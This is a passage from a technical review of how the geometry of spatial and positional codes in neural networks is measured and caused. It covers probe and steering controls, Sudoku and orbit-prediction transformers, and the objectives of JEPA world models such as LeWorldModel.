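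The failure rules out a pair of global axes that a probe can find from a few continents. It doesn't rule out a map on a curved sheet, because a flat fit to one part of the sheet goes wrong elsewhere. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better than chance in the easier test described earlier, which left out single countries. When the researchers held out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, the largest model's average error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, where chance is 0.5. They took this as evidence of one shared code for cities, lakes and buildings, but a probe could also transfer from French cities to French lakes if both shared a direction for France.

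Kutluozen and colleagues kept the range of positions the same and changed the appearance of the scene instead. When they fitted probes to drawings in one style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true position fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training thus produced position directions that partly carry over to a new style. However, correlation is unaffected by errors of scale. Even after the researchers rescaled the predictions to fit the new style, the R² was only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

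### Edits change behaviour as predicted

To test whether IRIS uses its position code, Zhang shifted the hidden states at layer 5 along each probe's weight vector by varying amounts. Zhang then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities moved from the originals. The correlation between the size of the shift and the divergence was about 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

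The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. For a small shift,

KL ≈ ½ *c* α²

where *c* depends on the direction and is never negative. Unless the output completely ignores a direction, a bigger push along it causes a bigger change. If the response is exactly quadratic and the shifts are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is 0.97, the value that Zhang found. A random direction would probably have given much the same result, but Zhang reports no such control.

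The size of the change is more informative than the correlation. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. A standard inequality implies that this ball edit moved at most about 3% of the probability, so it hardly affected the predictions. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But the same α may correspond to different distances on the screen for the two objects, so the comparison should use shifts of equal size in pixels.

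A random-direction control can test whether steering by the same amount in any direction would have the same effect. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered the numerical ratings that a small Llama model gave of its own states. The probe direction for wellbeing moved the rating by 5.28 points, more than any of 20 random directions of equal length. The probe direction for interest moved the rating by only 0.77 points, less than the strongest random direction, which moved it by at least 2.6. A single random direction isn't enough of a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that one such direction changed how often a model wrote a certain kind of story event by 7 to 8 percentage points at two strong settings, although the probe's direction had a much larger effect.

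An edit can change behavior more than edits along random directions do without acting through the intended variable. Hidden states vary mostly in a small part of their space, and a random direction lies mainly outside it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes an edit meant to change whether a language-model agent asks or acts. The researchers set the hidden state's projection on a probe direction to the average for the opposite decision. In one model, this changed 9 of 76 decisions. The same procedure changed none along random directions, but all 76 along a direction for writing style. The random control was also weak because hidden states for the two decisions have nearly the same average projection on a random direction, so the procedure barely moved the hidden state. A good control has to move the state as far as the edit being tested does, and some controls should use directions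 for other variables that the network represents. The taxi teleportation test did this by using the directions of the wrong intersections.

Testing a targeted prediction is stricter because a disturbance is unlikely to produce the predicted result by accident. For IRIS, a researcher could shift the ball's code by a quarter of the screen to the right, generate the next frame and check whether the ball appears there. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports failures of this kind. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction all changed a model's answers, but none consistently made them more accurate, and one trained edit did no better than a random direction of equal size.

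Spies and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing the features of maze-solving networks would change their paths in a specific, predicted way. Each input lists the passages of a maze, and the network writes out the path to a goal. Using a sparse dictionary, the researchers found a feature for each passage. They then switched on the feature for a passage that the maze didn't have and checked whether the network's path fitted the altered maze. They ran 200 tests per passage. In the network that used two directions for each passage, the edit worked in 35% of cases. This is stronger evidence that a model uses the measured code than the correlation of 0.97 in IRIS, because a random disturbance would rarely produce a valid path through a wall in the original maze.

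Spies and colleagues also calculated passage directions from the weights of the first-layer attention heads. In the same network, these directions closely matched the dictionary's once the researchers allowed for the shared semicolon direction. This match is good evidence that the directions belong to the network, because neither method fitted directions to maze labels. The researchers used the labels only to help identify which dictionary feature stood for which passage.

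Switching passages off worked less well than switching them on. The researchers suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Later layers might also recover the passage from other tokens, because the input still lists it. These features represent passages between cells, so the experiment shows that the networks use a map of the maze but doesn't reveal the dimensions or angles of a position code.

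There is weaker evidence that language models use their maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in Llama-2-7B whose weights resemble the probe directions, and set two of these "space neurons" to zero. For one, five of the ten predictions that worsened most were of the word "Europe". For the other, almost all of the ten came from descriptions of climate. These units affect geographic predictions, but the results fit units that represent regions and climates at least as well as units that represent coordinates. The researchers also fixed one unit at a series of values and saw the model's answers shift, but that unit tracked dates rather than locations.

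Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the hidden states of city names in two smaller language models so that a probe's output moved towards the city's true coordinates or away from them. Predictions of the city's country became more accurate when the output moved towards the true coordinates and less accurate when it moved away. Because the effect depended on the direction of the edit, it is better evidence than a general change in the output. But a code for countries would give the same result, because moving the probe's output towards Paris also moves it towards France. A test could distinguish a position code from a country code by moving the probe's output for a city a short distance within its country and checking whether the model's answers about nearby towns change.

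Failed edits are also hard to interpret. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe weight vectors had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-in-means direction for the same concept, and steered weakly. A formula that counts only the part of an edit along the difference-in-means direction correctly predicted how the steering effect varied across 14 directions. An edit along a probe direction may therefore have a weak effect even if the network uses the variable, because most of the edit went in directions that have little effect on the output.

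### Using position does not fix the shape of the code

Even with good evidence that a network uses position, the measured dimensions and angles could come from the method rather than the network. On the sixteen-cell grid, a two-variable probe was perfect even when the code had fifteen dimensions. A successful edit doesn't determine the angles either. Let *u*, *v* and *n* be perpendicular vectors of equal length, where *u* and *v* shift *x* and *y* in the network's output and later layers ignore *n*. Adding *u* + *n* changes the output exactly as adding *u* does, and the same holds for *v* + *n* and *v*, so steering gives the same results with either pair. But the angle between *u* and *v* is 90°, while the angle between *u* + *n* and *v* + *n* is 60°.

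Processing the hidden states before measuring them can create a similar ambiguity. Tehenan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.2's spatial code becomes more structured in deeper layers. After PCA, the vectors for "above" and "below" were 43° short of opposite at layer 8, 38° at layer 16 and 12° at layer 24. In the full hidden state, the figures at the same layers were 58°, 67° and 63°. For this pair, the trend appears only after PCA. PCA may have removed irrelevant content that hid a real trend, but the researchers would need to check that the discarded part doesn't affect the model's answers about space.

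### What a claim about dimension or angle has to report

Besides the details of layer, sample and formula that make dimension counts comparable, a convincing claim needs evidence that links the geometry to the network:

- **Baselines with tuned penalties.** These include an untrained copy of the network and the raw input. For place names, they also include static word vectors and the average position of each country.
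- **Scores on whole regions left out of the fitting.** Papers should also give the accuracy within regions, because a good overall score may reflect only the sorting of places into countries.
- **The reverse score and its upper limit.** If the reverse score is low, the paper should add a curved fit.
- **Edits with a stated target.** The shift should be in map units, such as one cell or one kilometre. The paper should say how often the output moved to the predicted place, and how often it did so with control directions that moved the hidden state equally far.
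- **For a dimension, results for a range of sizes.** A claim that a code has two dimensions needs two results. Replacing those two dimensions should be enough to move the network from any place to any other, and replacing all the other dimensions should leave its estimate of position unchanged.
- **For an angle, more than one estimate.** Difference-in-means directions and the reverse fit should agree on uncorrelated data, before and after any PCA and across several training runs. The paper should also give the range of angles from shuffled labels.
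- **For an angle, a test of each direction alone.** An edit along the direction for distance should change answers about distance and leave answers about height as they were.

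## How data, input format and training objective shape the geometry

When a measured geometry is a real property of the network, its main possible causes in training are the statistics of the data, the format in which positions enter the network, and the objective. Showing that one of these is a cause requires changing it while keeping everything else the same, which only some of the studies below did.

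### Symmetry in word statistics

Language models tend to store the months on a circle and historical years on an open, rippled curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces these shapes to how often words appear near one another. Its proofs concern simple word vectors, such as those from word2vec, which depend only on these frequencies.

Let *P*(*i*) be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) the frequency with which *i* and *j* appear in the same stretch of text. The starting point is a table with the entries

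*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ log [ *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)) ]

An entry in the word co-occurrence table is positive when two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work showed that each principal component of the trained word vectors is an eigenvector of this table, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, each row of the months' part of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, so together they trace a circle.

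Four seasons are enough to show this. If the matrix entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones, the eigenvalues are 2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The largest belongs to a constant eigenvector, which disappears when we subtract the mean. The two eigenvectors at 0.8 put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order, and the one at 0.4 alternates in sign from each season to the next. The square's two dimensions hold 80% of the remaining variance, and the participation ratio is 2.8.

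When there are more words and the association between them fades smoothly as the time between them grows, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Plots of the top two components therefore show a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve because the waves don't have to join up.

For maps, a linear probe can likewise read latitude by adding a set of waves into an approximately straight ramp, and each extra wave reduces the error. With *r* components, the bound on the squared error falls as 1/*r* for a timeline but only as 1/√*r* for a map, so halving the map's bound requires quadrupling the number of components. This may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed few components to rank places by latitude and many more to predict the coordinates.

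The researchers also tested the theory by deleting data. They took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, removed every entry pairing one month with another, and built vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving aside the ambiguous "May". Other words evidently supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". The deletion affects only 144 entries, while every seasonal word strengthens the yearly wave. In a smaller version of the test, a handful of highly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

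This is a controlled test for word vectors, but for language models the evidence is that the measured shapes resemble the predicted ones. For example, the leading components for the 48 contiguous US states vary slowly across the country, much as they would if the association between two states depended only on the distance between them. The theory also leaves out the effect of context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's codes for the months become more circular from layer to layer.

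Symmetry in the data also doesn't determine the shape of the position code by itself. The grid walkers' world is just as regular, yet the transformers stored position along straight axes and the recurrent networks arranged it differently.

### A Sudoku code built from rows, columns and boxes

A world's rules can also group places that are far apart. In Sudoku, each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an eight-layer transformer that solved 97.5% of new puzzles after training on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million others. Each placement, such as a 9 in row 3 and column 5, is a single token, so the input doesn't show which cells share a row.

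The researchers fitted linear probes to the hidden state just after the clues. Probes for the digit in a cell were right at most 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect from the middle layers on, and probes for which digits a cell could still take were perfect in layers 4 to 6. A digit can go in an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe for possible digits only has to combine three signals. Those signals don't determine which digit a cell holds, because a digit can appear in the cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself.

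The angles fit this account closely. Suppose the direction for "this digit could go here" is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. The directions for two cells would then have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share one of these groups and 2/3 if they share two. At layer 6, the measured averages were 0.33 to 0.34 for one shared group, about 0.65 for two and −0.02 for none. For each digit, 27 directions can therefore represent all 81 cells. The directions for two cells at opposite ends of a row are about 70° apart, while those for two cells that touch diagonally across the corner of a box are at right angles. As in the taxi model's affordance packing, what the rules allow matters more than distance.

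To test whether the network uses the code, the researchers overwrote the three directions for a digit so that the digit seemed to be already present in a cell's row, column and box. This changed the network's top prediction in at least 99% of cases in the middle layers. But it also did so in at least 95% of cases in the earliest layers, before the code has formed, so the change is not very specific evidence that the network uses the code. An experiment on three attention heads is more convincing. Replacing a head's output with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in the head's own part of the grid by 0.94 to 1.69, and slightly lowered them in a comparable part.

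The paper's conclusion that the rules of the puzzle shaped the code is plausible, but it is based on one network trained on one set of rules. A direct test would be to train the same network on Latin squares, which have rows and columns but no boxes, and check whether the box directions disappear.

### Coordinates cut into tokens

A network can also receive coordinates directly and still learn a poor map. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it briefly on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. Its force predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of Newtonian mechanics.

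In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the input format. The model of Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a token with its own vector of 768 initially random numbers. The vectors of neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network had to learn the order of the bins from the data.

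Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the published model's token vectors and got an R² of about 0.86 for both *x* and *y*. If the bins are spread evenly over the coordinate range, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit projected onto the probe directions became four blurred clusters, one for each quadrant.

Errors in position matter because gravity depends on distance. The force is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* = √(*x*² + *y*²) is the distance from the sun, so a 10% error in *r* produces an error of about 20% in the force. However, the probe tests only for a linear map in the token vectors, before the first layer. Later layers may build a better map, and the accurate orbits suggest that the network has finer information about position than this probe can find.

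To find out what improves the map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the share of variance that the probe missed followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the data cut the missing share by more than half, and doubling the number of bins multiplied it by 2.5. Widening the token vectors beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. With 7,000 bins, 768-dimensional vectors gave no better map than 32-dimensional ones.

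Part of the advantage of having few bins may come from scoring the probe on the same bins it was fitted to. With 32 dimensions, a probe would explain about half the variance at 64 bins even if the vectors were random, but only 3% at 1,024 bins.

Feeding the coordinates in as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, since the numbers already preserve the spatial layout. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attributed the poor performance of plain numbers to small errors that build up as the network feeds its predictions back into itself, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With a well-chosen noise level, plain numbers gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every amount of data. Without the noise, plain numbers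 could do worse than tokens when data were plentiful, which may explain Vafa and colleagues' result.

### Ellipses or forces

Even with a map built into the input, the network didn't represent gravity precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could use. They probed every layer of networks that could use the last 100 positions and of networks that could use only the last two. The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer.

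| Positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The laws of motion explain the difference. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

To predict the next position from only two earlier ones, a network needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. The networks with longer memory also made smaller errors, so training for accuracy alone does not favor Newton's description in terms of forces.

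A poor map therefore doesn't fully explain why the 2025 model missed the law of gravity, because a network with a good map still learned Kepler's ellipses instead. The model's long memory may also have contributed. But Liu and colleagues measured whether force was readable, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what a network does when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network that sees only two positions might still fail Vafa and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues also simplified the task by using one time step instead of the original two.

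### Models that predict their own next state

Most of the models so far learn by predicting something in their data, such as a word or a position. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a model with a different target. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). An encoder turns the image at time *t* into a latent state *z*(*t*), here a vector of 192 numbers. A predictor takes this state and the agent's action and produces an estimate *ẑ*(*t*+1) of the next latent state. Training minimises

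‖*ẑ*(*t*+1) − *z*(*t*+1)‖²

The model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so its latent code can omit details that don't help with prediction. To plan, it encodes an image of the goal, uses the predictor to simulate many action sequences, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal's latent state. The planner measures closeness by straight-line distance in the latent space, so the geometry of the code directly affects what the agent does.

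This objective has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and the loss is zero. Engineers prevent this in two main ways. A *stop-gradient* treats the next state *z*(*t*+1) as a fixed target during each update, so that training can't lower the loss by moving the target. A *regulariser* adds a penalty when the latent states are badly distributed. LeWorldModel's regulariser, SIGReg, projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that departs from a standard bell curve. If every projection followed that curve, the states would form a round Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 192 dimensions.

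### What a stopped gradient changes

Ren and colleagues worked out the effect of the stop-gradient for a linear encoder and the best possible linear predictor. Without it, the loss that remains is

variance of the next latent state − variance that the predictor explains

The encoder can lower this loss by dropping whatever it can't predict, including noise. With a stop-gradient, the first term is constant during an update, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing the second. The loss then penalizes neither noise nor a curved path through the latent space for a state that moves steadily through the world.

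They checked this on a point moving round a circle, with 32 noisy measurements as the encoder's only input. The latent states formed a ring in the right order without a stop-gradient but were scattered with one, especially when the point moved fast or the recording was short. In a short recording, noise at one moment correlates by chance with noise at the next, and the encoder can learn this correlation as if it were signal.

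Training without a stop-gradient still needs protection against collapse. Ren and colleagues proposed a variance floor that constrains the latent states less than a Gaussian target does. For a random direction *u*, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − standard deviation of *z* · *u*)²

It is zero once the states vary enough along *u*, whatever shape they form.

### Smooth paths, ordered distances and planning

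Ren and colleagues then trained planning models on images of mazes seen from above. Most of the models had the same encoder and predictor and differed only in the objective. The researchers measured the geometry in two ways:

- *Jaggedness* is the length of a smooth route in the latent space divided by its length after a nine-step moving average. A smooth latent path scores about 1.
- *Distance correlation* is the rank correlation between the latent distance from one place to another and the shortest route between them through the maze.

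Success is the share of distant goals that the agent reached, averaged over six training runs.

| Objective | U-shaped maze: success | Distance correlation | Jaggedness | Larger maze: success | Distance correlation | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 65.0% | 0.68 | 5.03 | 71.6% | 0.63 | 4.48 |
| Stop-gradient, penalty on bends | 88.0% | 0.95 | 1.02 | 72.8% | 0.57 | 4.38 |
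| Stop-gradient, variance floor | 95.8% | 0.15 | 2.22 | 62.7% | 0.35 | 3.96 |
| Variance floor on a frozen stop-gradient encoder | 76.0% | 0.95 | 4.32 | 83.0% | 0.94 | 3.03 |
| VICReg (floor per coordinate, penalty on correlations) | 94.3% | 0.63 | 1.90 | 77.2% | 0.92 | 2.29 |
| Gaussian target (SIGReg) | 82.2% | 0.38 | 5.14 | 78.2% | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| Variance floor | 96.4% | 0.85 | 1.51 | 81.3% | 0.95 | 1.07 |
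| Variance floor, slow channels | 98.7% | 0.89 | 1.29 | 84.7% | 0.94 | 1.02 |

The cleanest comparison is between the variance floor with and without a stop-gradient. In both mazes, removing the stop-gradient made the paths smoother and the ordering of distances much more accurate. In the larger maze, it also raised the success rate from 62.7% to 81.3%. In the U-shaped maze, the success rate hardly changed even though the distance correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.85, so success doesn't always require good geometry over the whole maze.

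Ren and colleagues conclude that planning success is more closely related to smoothness than to the ordering of distances, but their table supports this for only one of the mazes. Across the eight objectives, the rank correlation between success and smoothness is about 0.7 in the U-shaped maze and 0.8 in the larger one. The rank correlation between success and distance correlation is about −0.1 in the U-shaped maze and 0.9 in the larger one. Smoothness is the more consistent predictor, but the ordering of distances predicts success at least as well in the larger maze.

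The differences grow when the agent sees only the corridor ahead and has to work out its position from successive views. Under this condition in the larger maze, the model with only a stop-gradient reached 21.2% of distant goals, the model with both a stop-gradient and a variance floor reached 46.0%, and the model with only a variance floor reached 75.3%.

### How a pushed block disappears from the code

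The variance floor has a drawback in tasks where the agent moves an object. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Linear readouts from the variance-floor model gave the agent's position with an R² of 0.97 on new episodes, but the R² for the pose of the resting block was −0.27. Adding a stop-gradient raised the R² for the block's pose to 0.72.

The participation ratio measures how many directions a code uses, not which objects it describes, so it doesn't reveal the loss of information about the block. The ratio was 13.4 for the stop-gradient alone, which kept little information about the block (0.20), compared with 13.0 for the variance floor and 14.8 for the floor with a stop-gradient.

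Ren and colleagues explain the loss as a competition for space. Suppose two independent variables compete for one latent dimension. Each has a persistence φ, the fraction of its value that carries over to the next step, and a share δ of its variance that the model can't predict from the current state and action. If the "old" variable already occupies the dimension, the "new" one can enter

- without a stop-gradient, if δ(old) > δ(new) + (φ(old) − φ(new))²
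- with a stop-gradient, if φ(new) > φ(old).

For example, suppose the agent's position has φ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, because its own actions explain most of its movement. The block's position has φ = 0.95 and δ = 0.0975, because the block usually rests and moves only when hit. Without a stop-gradient, the agent's position can displace the block's, since 0.0975 is greater than 0.0125, but the block's can't displace the agent's. With a stop-gradient, the block's position is favored because it is more persistent.

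This suggests favouring slow variables directly. Ren and colleagues required one-eighth of the latent dimensions to change slowly, and had the predictor copy the current state and add only the change. The R² for the resting block rose to 0.79, and planning success rose from 75.0% to 87.3%.

Planning success is a weak test of what the code contains. The variance-floor model lost the block from its code but succeeded about as often as the stop-gradient version that kept it (75.0% and 76.9%). The variance-floor model may still store the block in a form that a linear readout fitted on some episodes can't decode in new ones.

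### Gaussian targets in worlds that are not Gaussian

A Gaussian target assumes that the values of spatial variables form a round cloud, but many don't. For example, the two joint angles of a robot arm lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, because each angle returns to its start after a full turn. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to give similar vectors to images of nearby states while matching the distribution of the vectors to a target. They combined three worlds with three targets and measured how well a linear readout recovered the true state (R²).

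| World | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a plane, Gaussian | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction, sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles, torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target performed best in each world. The torus result of 0.996 is the average of only the five runs out of ten that trained successfully. The other five averaged 0.597.

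Much of the drop in score in the lower rows seems to come from having too few dimensions. The Gaussian target had two dimensions, but a direction on a sphere takes three coordinates, and a pair of angles on a torus takes four, a sine and a cosine for each angle. An encoder that kept two of three coordinates would score 0.667, and one that kept two of four would score 0.5, almost exactly the measured values. With the three-dimensional sphere target, the torus world scored close to 0.75, as expected if the encoder kept three of four coordinates.

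Another experiment shows that the target's shape also matters. The world consisted of a pair of 64-dimensional spheres, which together take 130 coordinates. With a 130-dimensional Gaussian target, the model recovered the state with an R² of 0.795, compared with 0.967 when the target matched the spheres.

A Gaussian target can also have too many dimensions. In LeWorldModel's two-room task, the agent's position takes only two numbers, but a round Gaussian in 192 dimensions requires the encoder to spread its variance over all 192. *Sub-JEPA* relaxed this requirement by applying the Gaussian test separately within 32 random subspaces of six dimensions each. Over six runs, planning success rose from 84.3% to 95.0%. With a single subspace of 192 dimensions, it was 87.0%, so most of the gain came from dividing the space.

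The effective rank of the latent states also fell in all four tasks the researchers tried, and planning broadly improved most where the rank fell most. They take this as evidence that a lower rank improves planning. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only four tasks, and the change to the regulariser could have lowered the rank and improved planning separately.

### Readable positions and unreliable plans

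A planner can perform badly even when its position code is almost perfectly linear. In Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel, linear probes recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. The original team's published weights reached 84% of goals 25 frames ahead when the agent had 50 steps, but 14% of goals 100 frames ahead when it had 150 steps. The team's own published material includes both settings. On the same fifty episodes, changing how the goal was constructed was alone enough to lower success from 84% to 8%.

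The probe can't detect such differences because it tests only the encoder. Some of Singh's early evaluations used a low-resolution stand-in for the real environment by mistake, and planning was worse than random, yet the position probe still scored 0.99. Accurate prediction of the next step didn't guarantee good plans either. With the two most accurate of three sets of weights, the agent ended up farther from distant goals than one that moved at random. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

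Ren and colleagues found a similar gap between readability and geometry in models trained on first-person walks through reconstructed city blocks and buildings. Over ten scenes, the Gaussian target gave the most accurate linear readout of position, with an average error of 2.1 metres, compared with 3.1 metres for the variance floor with slow channels. But the top two principal components reproduced the street layout better under the variance floor with slow channels, which scored 0.63, compared with 0.21 for the Gaussian target. A probe can recover position from weak directions, whereas a planner that uses plain distance gives most weight to the strongest ones.

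A model can succeed at a task even when its predictions are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared the latent states a model predicts over a sequence of actions with those it computes from the real images. TD-MPC2, which is trained with rewards, performed well on simple control tasks even though its predictions drifted badly. When the researchers removed the parts trained on rewards and planned with the latent predictions alone, performance from images dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. LeWorldModel has no such parts to compensate for poor predictions, so its planning results are better evidence about its latent space, although they also depend on the planner and the choice of goals.

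### Which causes the experiments isolate

The strongest evidence is about input format and training objective. Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins, the amount of data and the memory length one at a time, and the readable quantities changed each time. Ren and colleagues compared the same variance floor with and without a stop-gradient over six training runs, although they tuned the learning rate and the weight of the floor separately for each. Nicollier and colleagues changed only the target distribution and its regulariser. Adding the task of predicting the next latent state also made the taxi model's hidden states more compact.

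The controlled evidence on data is narrower. Deleting word pairs tested the theory of symmetry in word vectors, and the taxi models trained on different kinds of route showed that data can change a place code in a fixed architecture. Three other claims are inferences: that the symmetry theory extends to large language models, that Sudoku's rules produced the row, column and box directions, and that a poor map and a long memory explain the missing law of gravity.

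We can't use these experiments to rank the causes by the size of their effects, because each research group varied one factor in a different kind of environment. A comparison would need a single environment, such as the Manhattan street map, presented both as tokens and as continuous coordinates. For each format, some networks would be trained to predict the next input and others to predict their own next state.
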